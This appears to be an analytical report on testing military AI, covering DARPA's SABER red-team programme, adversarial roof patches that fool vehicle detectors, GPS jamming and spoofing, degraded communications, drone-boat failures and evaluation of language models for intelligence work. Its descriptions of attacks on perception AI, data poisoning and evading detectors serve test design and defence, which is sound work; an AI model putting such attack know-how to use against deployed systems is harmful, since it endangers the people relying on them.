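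SABER's documents leave some doubt about how the red team will get access. According to the solicitation, the team will receive no passwords, no planted backdoors and no copy of the model beforehand. In later answers, DARPA said it would give the team different amounts of information to examine the effect of access. These statements could both be true if the team has to break in during some runs and is briefed before others. A report on the trial should state how the team got access, because a team that steals a model has found a weakness in the network as well as in the AI.

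### What physical attacks have achieved

The term "white-box" can be misleading when applied to a physical attack. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection by a fixed camera above a street, avoids it because even an attacker who knows the whole model can change only a small part of the image. The study distinguishes attackers who do not know about the defences from those who have access to the defended model and design their pattern against it. This distinction is useful for military tests because a defence that works only while the enemy is unaware of it may not last long in a war.

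The attackers in *ARMOR* put a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on the roof of their own car. The study left out partly hidden cars and patches, which makes the attack easier to measure. But a trial for military use would have to include vehicles under trees or netting, because crews park them there.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed their patterns and photographed them from the air. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, which they had adapted to find cars from above. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what a typical enemy would achieve. They compared a poster-sized sheet on the roof, strips on the ground around three sides of the car, and strips on two sides only.

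In digital tests, the strips around three sides worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by an average of 85.51%. Outdoors, the roof sheet was more effective and more reliable, reducing the confidence score to between 19.7% and 34.3% of its normal value. Woo and Lee attribute the sheet's advantage to the camera having a consistent view of it.

A laboratory that chose a single attack for its field trial from the digital results would have chosen the wrong one. If that attack had then done badly outdoors, the laboratory might have concluded that the detector was safer than it was. Testing several attacks in the field, including some with mediocre digital results, would be better. Woo and Lee also tried to make their patterns more robust by simulating weather during design, but found that this did not necessarily help and could make the patterns worse.

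A detector may still report a car when its confidence falls, depending on the reporting threshold. Suppose it normally gives a car a score of 0.95 and the roof sheet cuts this to between 0.19 and 0.33. A system that reports everything above 0.5 would miss the car, while one that reports everything above 0.15 would still show it, probably along with many false alarms. Testers therefore need to know which threshold operators will use, and ideally they should also measure how many vehicles the operators miss.

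Moving from simulation to real vehicles causes similar problems. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) argues that camouflage designed in a simulator may not transfer well, partly because simulators contain few vehicle models and a fixed set of scenes. The paper may overstate these drawbacks because it proposes an alternative that works from real photographs, but Woo and Lee's reversal suggests that the general concern is justified.

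Neither car study tested a military system. The people who built the patterns also chose the detector and, in *ARMOR*, the kind of scene. Nobody was manoeuvring or trying to identify a target under fire. DARPA's solicitation lists factors that such experiments tend to leave out, including changes in light and weather, movement by both observer and target, and the sensor's own image processing. SABER is supposed to test attacks with these factors present.

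### The ground-vehicle and drone exercises

SABER divides the work among three groups. Contractors develop and integrate attack tools. Developers of existing military systems supply the vehicles and drones. A government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the effects. The contractors join the government team on site to form the red team.

In the ground exercise, an autonomous vehicle drives across terrain to a goal as fast as it can, while the red team tries to slow it by interfering with its perception. If the vehicle's estimate of its position or of what lies ahead is wrong, its route planning and driving suffer too. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, laser ranging and radar. DARPA told bidders they would have to consider effects on several sensors, so an attack on the cameras alone may achieve little.

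The vehicle may come from DARPA's RACER programme, since a bidder's question assumed so and DARPA did not correct it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, four RACER vehicles recently worked as a team at Fort Knox in Kentucky. They moved and detected simulated threats autonomously, but a human operator had to approve any firing. SABER's ground exercise measures loss of speed, but if vehicles like these go to war, an error in recognising a target could matter much more.

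Another problem with measuring speed is that a well-designed vehicle should slow down when it cannot interpret its sensor data. Under attack, it would lose more speed than a badly designed vehicle that kept driving towards a ravine. The slower vehicle would look more vulnerable unless the testers also counted collisions, wrong turns and operator interventions.

The drone exercise uses small helicopter-like drones on reconnaissance or strike missions. Their developers are adding autonomy so that the drones can carry on after jamming cuts off the human operator, and the red team attacks that autonomy. The drones can fly freely and may approach from any direction, so their paths are harder to predict than a ground vehicle's. But they carry cameras and perhaps thermal sensors, so the red team has fewer kinds of sensor to deceive than on a ground vehicle.

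Bastian chose the two systems for their variety and inferred that methods that work against both should also apply to new battlefield systems, but two examples are weak evidence for that. Both systems use AI that classifies or interprets sensor data, and DARPA has excluded generative AI, so the results will have little relevance to language models.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the government team sets a baseline using only existing tools. The contractors' tools come into use in the later experiments. DARPA expects the red team's score to be 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

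The programme's hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools will assess systems more effectively than one without them. The schedule cannot isolate the tools' effect, because by month nine the red team will also have spent eight more months learning about the same vehicle and might have improved even with the old tools. DARPA could separate the two effects by giving a second team equal time with the system and only the old tools. That would cost more, and DARPA has described SABER's budget as limited. A cheaper check would be to repeat some of the month-one attacks in month nine.

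The red team and the developers will not talk to each other during an experiment. DARPA will also vary how stealthy the attacks are. Stealth matters because an attack that the operator spots within a minute may do little harm, even if it completely fools the model. DARPA says it will consider a human supervisor's decisions as well as the machine's performance. However many runs each condition needs, a week will not leave time for many combinations of attack, access level, route and weather.

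### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA scores the red team with a single number, which it calls AI red team effectiveness:

R = 1/(aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c reflect how much P, T and C matter, and add up to 1. R rises as P, T and C fall, so a better attack has a higher R. R has no upper limit, and its lowest possible value is 1, for an attack that does not reduce performance and takes the maximum time and money.

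In an invented case, the weights are 0.5 for performance, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for cost. An attack slows a vehicle from 6 to 3 metres per second, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.4 and C is 0.3, the sum is 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.43, and R is 2.33. A different attack slows the vehicle only to 3.6 metres per second, so P is 0.6, but T and C are both 0.1. The sum is then 0.35, and R is 2.86.

The second attack does less damage and scores 23% higher. If the first attack had been the baseline, switching to the second would meet DARPA's target for month six. More extreme cases with the same weights show how far the score can drift from damage:

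| Attack | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the vehicle | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.56 |
| Slows it to 3.6 m/s, quickly and cheaply | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.86 |
| Halves its speed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 |
| Does nothing, at no cost and in no time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Halves its speed, at maximum time and cost | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

With these weights, a red team that did nothing would outscore one that spent its whole allowance and halved the vehicle's speed. DARPA can reduce the problem by giving performance more weight. If a, the performance weight, were 0.8, doing nothing would score only 1.25. But the problem remains as long as time and cost have any weight.

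Time and cost belong in the score because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack along a whole front, while an expensive one may happen only once. DARPA says it designed the score to bring out a range of workable trade-offs, and that it may change the weights between the two exercises to suit how each system is used. It will also decide how to scale time and cost after seeing each exercise's baseline results. A score of 3 against the vehicle and 3 against the drone would therefore not mean that the two were equally vulnerable.

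The percentage targets also depend on the baseline. A 40% improvement on 2.33 means reaching 3.26. The red team could do this by slowing the vehicle to about 1.5 metres per second for the same time and cost, or by keeping the damage the same and cutting time and cost by about two-thirds. A commander would want to know which had happened. Publishing P, T and C separately would show this, as would setting a minimum level of damage below which an attack did not count.

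### An error in the drone measure, and another about risk

The briefing slides and the solicitation, both dated March 12, 2025, disagree about the drone exercise. The slides define P as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the mission success rate without an attack. Taken literally, this definition gives a stronger attack a lower score.

Suppose a drone normally completes 80% of its missions. One attack cuts that to 40%, so the failure rate is 60% and P is 60/80, or 0.75. A stronger attack cuts success to 20%, so the failure rate is 80% and P is 1. A higher P lowers R, so the stronger attack gets the worse score. If every mission failed, P would be 1.25, but it should stay between 0 and 1.

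The solicitation avoids this by defining P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, and describes the red team's aim as reducing the drones' success rate. P is then 40/80, or 0.5, for the weaker attack and 20/80, or 0.25, for the stronger one, so R rises with the damage, as it should. The slides were probably just labelled carelessly. DARPA updated the solicitation twice in April 2025, so anyone using the score should check the definition in the final version.

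The slides also describe 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, which is harder to excuse as a labelling mistake. As DARPA defines the score, R rises with vulnerability, so 1/R falls and would serve better as a rough measure of resistance. In the invented case, 1/R is 0.43 when the attack halves the vehicle's speed. If an equally quick and cheap attack cut the speed by only a tenth, P would be 0.9 and 1/R would be 0.63, so the vehicle that lost less speed would appear to be at greater risk.

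Even R is a poor measure of risk, which also depends on how likely an enemy is to try the attack and on what follows if it works. A drone that turns back without completing its mission counts the same in the success rate as one that strikes the wrong building. The red team can supply evidence about how hard an attack is, but someone else has to combine it with intelligence about the enemy and a judgement about the consequences.

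### Whether the danger is unknown or overstated

DARPA justifies SABER by arguing that nobody knows how much danger these attacks pose in the field. Bastian called the operational risks "unknown" in his slides, and DARPA now calls them "largely unknown" on the programme's web page. But RAND had concluded in a study three years earlier that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon's systems than academic research implies.

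Both sources hold that researchers have given the attacker too much help. DARPA's solicitation treats the published results as a large upper bound on what attacks can do, and leaves open whether attacks reach it in practice. Zhang and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they often do. An enemy needs a lot of information to design a good attack and must deliver it physically, and there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the danger further.

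Their argument about information is the least convincing part, at least judging by their own digital test, in which the uninformed attacker did almost as well as the fully informed one. Such an attacker would still need money and time to collect and label its own training data. The case for reassurance depends more on how hard it is to deliver an attack physically, and Woo and Lee's results on that are mixed. Their best digital attack was no longer the most effective outdoors, but another attack still cut the detector's confidence by about 66% to 80%.

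A red team should try simple methods as well as sophisticated ones, because a recogniser that misses a launcher has failed whichever method hid it. An enemy that can hide the launcher under a tarpaulin doesn't need an adversarial patch, and the Marines under the cardboard box didn't use a mathematical attack either. When the team tests a patch on a vehicle's roof, it should also test a plain sheet of the same size as a control. Otherwise, it may attribute to the pattern an effect that comes merely from covering part of the vehicle.

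SABER could help to test RAND's claim about sensors. If combining sensors gives real protection, the ground vehicle, which has about five types, should resist attack better than a drone with only one or two. The comparison would be rough, because the two exercises measure different things and the machines move differently. A cleaner test would attack the same vehicle with some of its sensors switched off and then with all of them working.

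Zhang and colleagues also compare AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The advantage went to whichever side first noticed that its equipment had been defeated, withdrew it and replaced it. The researchers estimate that developing a fix for an attack on AI would take days to weeks and training personnel would take weeks, though a software update could go out within hours. The time needed to notice the attack varies widely and depends partly on luck.

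RAND adds that updating the model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone has detected it. This is compatible with AI having weaknesses nobody knows how to fix, because an update that recognises one pattern may not help against the next. SABER's score counts the time the attacker needs, but not the time the defenders take to notice the attack and recover. On RAND's account, the defenders' time may decide who gains from the exchange.

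RAND's conclusion is best read as applying to an enemy outside the network who tries to hide objects from systems like the one in its scenario. It does not cover decoys, poisoned data or attacks that begin with a cyber intrusion. DARPA is right that the danger from those in combination is still largely unmeasured, at least in public. This does not mean the danger is large, and DARPA has an interest in stressing the uncertainty because it needs a reason to fund the programme.

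### The 2026 contracts and the missing results

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 1, 2026. A notice for Bastian's programme records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems in New Hampshire. DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of paying a fixed price, on the grounds that there were few or no past data for estimating the work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA wants the company to develop techniques across all four types of attack.

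Lockheed Martin won a $4,699,075 contract, according to another notice for Bastian's programme. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists 51 bids and an end date of January 31, 2028. The software company Kitware announced on May 4, 2026 that it had a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company contributing experience in autonomous systems (Kitware, 2026). The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

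Under SABER, DARPA is paying Kitware and BAE for ways to attack AI and to measure the effects, though the work may well lead to better defences. Some of the publicity makes SABER sound like a programme to protect AI. Kitware wrote of developing techniques to protect against attacks, and the trade magazine's headline described BAE as helping to defend military AI.

If the 24-month schedule began in February 2026, the ground exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments at about the end of June, August, November and February. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. On that timetable, the red team should already have its baseline and perhaps its first results with the new tools. No results appear to be public.

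Their absence is little evidence of how the exercises went, because everyone who takes part on site needs at least a Secret clearance and contractors must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA intends to pass the methods to organisations including US Cyber Command, the Army's office for simulation and training, and the now much smaller DOT&E.

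## Testing with degraded sensors, navigation and communications

Fog, mud on a lens or a weak radio signal can make an AI err, even without the attacks that SABER's red team devises. These conditions are easier to test than deliberate attacks on perception, because a laboratory can set most of them to a chosen severity and repeat them. Testers need to record that severity, because a report that a drone "coped with fog" is of little use to a commander if nobody measured how far the drone could see.

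### Producing and grading each condition

Meteorologists grade fog by its optical range, V, the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. The share of light that gets through over a distance d is about e^(−3d/V). For an object 100 metres away, that is 74% when the range is 1 km, 37% at 300 metres and 5% at 100 metres. Testers can reproduce these ranges in a laboratory with water mist in a chamber or dust blown across a track, and measure them with a lamp and a light detector. Thermal cameras and radar respond differently to the same fog, so testers should also record what each sensor received. Darkness needs a separate scale, usually lux, which measures the light falling on a surface.

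Testers can imitate sensor damage by covering a tenth or a third of a lens with mud, switching off some of a laser scanner's beams, or turning a camera slightly on its mount. A misaligned camera is easy to overlook because its picture still looks normal. An error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres, which could be enough to make a vehicle drive into a ditch it had detected.

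A vehicle can lose its satellite navigation signal or receive a false one. Testers grade jamming by its duration and by how much stronger it is than the satellite signal at the receiver. Without a signal, a vehicle estimates its position from its wheels, motion sensors or landmarks, and the errors build up. An estimate that drifts by 2% of the distance travelled is 100 metres out after 5 km. For false signals, testers record the size of the position error and how fast it grows. Software can easily reject a sudden jump of 500 metres, but an error that grows by half a metre per second reaches 60 metres after two minutes and may look like ordinary drift.

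Testers often feed simulated satellite signals into the receiver through a cable, because broadcasting them could mislead nearby aircraft. The cable bypasses the antenna, which can determine whether jamming works. According to UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate*, Russia has moved from four-element to 16-element antennas on its guided bombs, and some bombs carry two. Jamming a receiver with 32 elements requires interference from at least 32 directions at once, so a laboratory with one jammer might wrongly conclude that nobody could jam it. Journalists who studied satellite images found that the bombs hit tree belts, where troops shelter, 1.3 times as often as expected by chance in one sector in 2025, and between nearly 2 and 3.5 times as often in another sector in 2026. The sectors differ, so the antennas may not explain the whole change. The bombs are not AI systems, but a drone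 could carry the same antenna.

To test degraded communications, testers can place an emulator between the operator's console and the vehicle. The emulator, a device or program, delays messages, limits how much data gets through and discards some of it. If the vehicle is moving at 5 metres per second, a one-second delay means the operator sees it five metres behind its actual position. An average loss rate can hide long interruptions. A link that drops every tenth message and a link that cuts out for six seconds in every minute both lose 10%, but each time the second link cuts out, the vehicle travels 30 metres without instructions.

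### Simulation, hardware in the loop and field ranges

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's real computer, and sometimes its real sensors, sit on a bench while a simulator supplies their inputs. The method falls between pure simulation and a field trial.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Limited by the models of sensors, terrain and weather | Low, so thousands of runs are practical | Near exact |
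| Hardware in the loop | Real computers and receivers in imitation surroundings | Moderate | High |
| Field range | Real terrain, dust and machinery | High, with few runs a day | Low, because light and weather change |

Bench tests can reveal faults that a simulation misses, such as a processor that falls behind when too many sensor readings arrive together, but they cannot show how wheels slip in mud. A sensible laboratory simulates many conditions, checks timing and receivers on the bench, and tests a selection of the conditions at the range. The selection should include some that appeared harmless in simulation, because otherwise the testers would not find failures that the simulation missed.

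DARPA's RACER programme for off-road driving gives an idea of how slow field testing is. In March 2023 three research teams ran their software on identical vehicles in the Mojave Desert, so DARPA could compare it fairly. According to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), the teams completed more than 55 driverless runs in 16 days with a fleet of 12 vehicles. They covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles an hour, with top speeds of about 25. DARPA's summary does not give how often a vehicle got stuck or a person had to intervene.

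DARPA has published even less about RACER's later events. At Fort Hood in October 2025, soldiers demonstrated a driverless vehicle carrying a rocket-propelled mine-clearing charge. In November a cavalry regiment sent RACER vehicles to scout during a live exercise against other troops, which is closer to an operational test. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) quotes a sergeant's praise for the system but gives no failure rate for the exercise or for the programme's final experiment.

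The four-vehicle trial at Fort Knox on October 15, 2026, was a demonstration. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, about two dozen official visitors watched the system's first complete run, from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground. The operator received each detection as a cropped image, so cutting the link would have been an informative test, but Tom's Hardware mentions no attempt to cut it. DARPA planned further trials with soldiers for December.

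RACER's designers assumed that GPS would be unreliable or unavailable, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. The vehicles build their own maps from their sensors. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes soldiers at Fort Hood directing vehicles by assigning a GPS location. A vehicle can do both, receiving its destination as coordinates and finding the way with cameras and lasers. Without GPS, though, it could drive well and still arrive in the wrong place, so a test without satellite navigation should measure the final position error as well as whether the vehicle kept moving.

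### What to measure

Testers should report performance at each level of degradation, because an average can hide a sudden drop. Suppose a recogniser is right 95% of the time in clear air, 92% when visibility is 1 km, 88% at 300 metres and 25% at 100 metres. Its average of 75% doesn't match its accuracy in any of the four conditions. A commander needs to know that the recogniser becomes useless somewhere between 300 and 100 metres, and testers should test more levels in that range to find where the drop occurs.

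Testers should also check whether a recogniser's confidence falls when its accuracy does. A recogniser is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Two recognisers might both be right 25% of the time in thick fog, with one reporting 30% confidence and the other 90%. The first is much safer because the system can pass its low-confidence detections to a person.

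The US Air Force described a failure of the second kind in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*) that an experimental recogniser did well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

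The account of this test does not say how many images the Air Force used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change lowered accuracy. Weather was not one of the changes. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson did. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, described the underlying problem as too many images from one viewpoint and too few from others. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead pictures of enemy missiles and hardly any from the side.

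Snow had a similar effect on Maven. Its 2024 accuracy of about 60% fell to 30% for tanks in snow, according to The Kyiv Independent, which cited Bloomberg. The soldiers' score of 84% was not specific to snow, which also makes tanks harder for people to see. The drop therefore does not show how much worse Maven was than a soldier looking at the same pictures. Both the Maven and the Air Force results are old, and neither system appears to have a later public score.

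Testers can use fog and simulated backdoor attacks to check the separate monitors that the National Academies recommend. They should record how long a monitor takes to raise an alarm, what the vehicle does in the meantime, and how often the monitor raises an alarm in clear air.

When a communications link fails, a vehicle can stop, turn back, wait or carry on, and the right choice depends on where it is. Testers should write down what the designers intended the vehicle to do, then cut the link at difficult moments, such as halfway through a turn or just after the operator has approved a target. They should also test restoring the link, because a vehicle that receives ten delayed commands at once may carry out the wrong one.

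Stopping caused trouble in the Navy's drone-boat trials, though it may seem the safest choice. In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, becoming obstacles for other vessels, and crews towed them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a July test off California, another drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck, the Reuters journalist David Jeans reported.

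A few weeks before the collision, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If so, communication failed between pieces of software, without any enemy jamming. A laboratory should therefore delay and drop messages between those pieces as well as on the radio link. Before any towing, it should also check that a disabled boat ignores old commands.

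These were real tests, although the Navy had designed the July one partly to show off its best boats. They prove that such failures can happen but not how often, because the number of runs without trouble is not public. The Pentagon's innovation unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

Later trials went better. A different boat, the T38 Devil Ray, operated for 192 hours off California without a crew or escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). For part of that time it only had to hold its position, so the trial provides little evidence of how boats behave in a group. Anduril and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai also demonstrated a 368-ton vessel with Lattice for about three and a half hours. The companies said the demonstration included emergency responses to system failures, according to The Maritime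 Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. This demonstration is weaker evidence than a trial in which independent testers choose the failures.

The Navy has not waited for such a trial to be made public. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 it had deployed a medium-sized drone boat for the first time. The public record also lags behind the classified one. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that GAO released an unclassified version of a report on the Navy's autonomous systems in June 2026. GAO had completed the classified version in March 2025, before any of the three failures.

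### Testing combinations of faults

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a ground vehicle at four visibility levels, with satellite navigation that is normal, lost or false; a radio link that is normal, intermittent or absent; and sensors that are intact or damaged. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 conditions. Testing each one ten times would require 720 runs, or 60 days at 12 runs a day. That rate may be optimistic. The full set would take around 210 days at the 2023 RACER test's rate of about 3.4 driverless runs a day, though RACER's courses were at least four miles long.

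A cheaper plan would introduce one fault at a time. It needs nine conditions, one with everything normal and eight with a single setting changed, and takes seven and a half days. But it would miss faults that are mild on their own and severe together. In this invented example, the figures are the share of missions that the vehicle completes:

| Visibility | Satellite navigation normal | Satellite navigation lost |
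|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% | 88% |
| Light dust | 90% | 48% |

Dust alone lowers the mission completion rate by 5 percentage points, and losing satellite navigation alone lowers it by 7. With both faults, the vehicle completes 48% of its missions, compared with the 83% it would complete if the two effects added up, because each fault removes the backup for the other. Without satellite navigation, the vehicle finds its position by recognising landmarks. It sees fewer landmarks in dust, which hardly matters while satellite navigation is available.

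Pairwise testing guards against this by including every pair of settings at least once. It takes at least 12 conditions here, because there are 12 pairs of visibility and navigation settings and each condition contains only one of them. The following 12 are enough:

| No. | Optical range | Navigation | Link | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear air | Normal | Normal | Sound |
| 2 | Clear air | Lost | Intermittent | Sound |
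| 3 | Clear air | False | Absent | Damaged |
| 4 | 1 km | Normal | Intermittent | Sound |
| 5 | 1 km | Lost | Absent | Sound |
| 6 | 1 km | False | Normal | Damaged |
| 7 | 300 m | Normal | Absent | Sound |
| 8 | 300 m | Lost | Normal | Damaged |
| 9 | 300 m | False | Intermittent | Damaged |
| 10 | 100 m | Normal | Normal | Damaged |
| 11 | 100 m | Lost | Absent | Damaged |
| 12 | 100 m | False | Intermittent | Sound |

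At ten runs each, this takes 10 days, but it misses most combinations of three or four settings. The four factors allow 102 combinations of three settings, and the table contains 48 of them. It omits 100-metre visibility with false navigation and no link, for example, although it includes every pair of those settings. That combination could be the most dangerous of all, because the vehicle cannot see the landmarks that would expose its false position and no operator can correct it.

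The short design is also better for detecting failures than for identifying their causes. If light dust and lost navigation together seriously impair the vehicle, it will perform badly in condition 5, but the testers may blame the missing communications link. To check, they would have to repeat condition 5 with the link restored. And if the designers made the vehicle stop whenever it loses its link, testers will learn almost nothing about the effects of dust or lost navigation from conditions 3, 5, 7 and 11.

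A laboratory with 20 days could spend the first 10 testing the conditions in the table. It could spend the rest on the conditions that produced the worst results and on any three-way combinations in which one fault removes the backup for another. Engineers who know the system can name many of these combinations in advance. Ten runs per condition will reveal a collapse in performance but not a small difference.

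Even the short design is hard to repeat after every update when updates are frequent. RACER's manager says his team can retrain its model for new terrain in a day instead of weeks, so a ten-day trial of each new version would take ten times as long as the retraining. A practical compromise is to run all 72 conditions in simulation after each update and return to the range when the results change or the vehicle moves to a new kind of terrain.

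### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine offers plenty of experience with real jamming but few controlled tests. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times likelier to succeed, because the drone no longer depends on constant manual control and a stable link. *Engines of war*, an article that draws on CSIS's work, gives hit rates of 10–20% for manually piloted drones and 70–80% for those with automatic guidance. Those ranges imply that hit rates rose by a factor of 3.5 to 8, which is consistent with CSIS's estimate only if the manual rate was near 20%.

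This is combat experience, and nobody randomly assigned the two kinds of drone to similar targets, so better crews may have received the better drones. Jamming can also make hits harder to count. In 2024 a supplier of automated targeting software told Reuters that electronic warfare around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation of strikes. The company had sold more than 15,000 units and could say that three tanks were "definitely destroyed", along with many logistics targets. A hit rate under jamming therefore depends partly on how analysts count drones whose video disappeared before impact.

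CSIS also reports that drones now recognise targets at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres before. A laboratory that tested only in good conditions could therefore overstate the average combat range by a factor of two.

The whole purpose of a strike drone's AI may be to finish an attack on a target the operator has chosen if jamming cuts the link. Longer flights without an operator are riskier. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error along the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Ukraine already sends AI-guided Hornet drones to search for targets more than 100 miles away, according to a weapons analyst cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Tests of such drones should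 count strikes on the wrong target separately from misses, because a single hit rate doesn't distinguish a bomb that lands in an empty field from one that hits a bus.

The HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, hit 5 of 14 targets (36%) in Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. The causes of the misses were mostly unrelated to Russian air defences and included unstable video. In a Lithuanian exercise, the drone hit 15 of 17 targets (88%), according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

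Jamming is one possible cause, since RBC-Ukraine reported that it repeatedly cut the drones' links to their operators near the front. But the drones may also have been incomplete. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* describes an internal German military presentation that listed three promised AI functions: guidance in the final approach, navigation in mid-flight and visual target acquisition. The drones tested in Ukraine did not have all three. If final guidance was missing, the trial tested how a remotely piloted drone copes with jamming, not the AI meant to solve that problem. Helsing rejected many of the criticisms, and Germany's defence ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post.

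It is also unclear whether the 14 attempts include drones that failed to take off. Bloomberg's sources said that only a quarter of the drones took off in one set of front-line trials, a figure that Helsing disputes. If the hit rate covers only drones that flew, the share of all drones that reached a target would be lower. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) found the HX-2 in use at the front by July 2026. Helsing may therefore have fixed some of the faults, although armies short of weapons also use imperfect ones. A fairer comparison would require flying the same version in both countries, recording the jamming and counting every attempted launch.

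## Testing language models and agents used for intelligence and planning

Testers need different methods for language models that summarize intelligence or draft plans than for strike drones. A drone either hits its target or misses, even if jamming makes it hard to find out which, but a summary of forty intelligence reports can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one report that mattered. Testers also need different methods for agents, which are language models that act through other software, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages.

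Language models and agents do many tasks, so a good score on summarising is weak evidence that a system plans well. They change whenever the vendor updates them, and they read documents that an enemy may have written. They usually influence a person who makes the decision, so testers also have to study what that person does when the model is wrong.

American forces already depend on language models. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven targeting system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Office use is much wider. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added two more vendors' models to its GenAI.mil platform on August 31, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield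 AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, more than 1.7 million people have used the platform, for tasks including planning and logistics.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI left out generative models, and outside researchers have not filled the gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* finds that only about 2% of AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules, relate to defence. Most of those concern text-based cyber attacks and biosecurity.

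### The call for an evaluation system

On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a system to test any vendor's AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined the DIU in the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the project consists of a set of benchmarks for government work and an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, records what it does and scores the results.

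The harness has to work on unclassified and classified networks, including air-gapped ones, which have no connection to outside networks. It must simulate a failing network, run automated attacks, and let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. These requirements cover much of what the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) set out two years earlier in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), which divided testing into four parts: the model, the system around it, the people using it, and realistic missions against realistic adversaries.

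Companies had 13 days to respond. No contract award appears to be public, though DIU may have chosen a company without announcing it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a likely user of such a harness, has also asked companies for mature methods and tools for testing AI in intelligence systems, which suggests that it did not have all it needed.

### Defining the task and a good score

DIU wants the benchmarks to identify which capabilities matter for a mission and break them into smaller tasks that testers can measure. If the mission is to warn of an enemy river crossing, these tasks might include finding the relevant reports among several hundred, extracting details about bridging equipment from each one, and noticing that two reports rely on the same informant. Testers who score these tasks separately can see which failure caused a bad warning.

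Summaries have to be marked by people because, unlike extraction tasks, they have no answer key. Testers can ask three analysts to mark the same summaries without telling them which ones a person wrote. The testers should then publish how often the analysts agreed. If the analysts often disagree, a two-point difference between vendors' scores may be noise.

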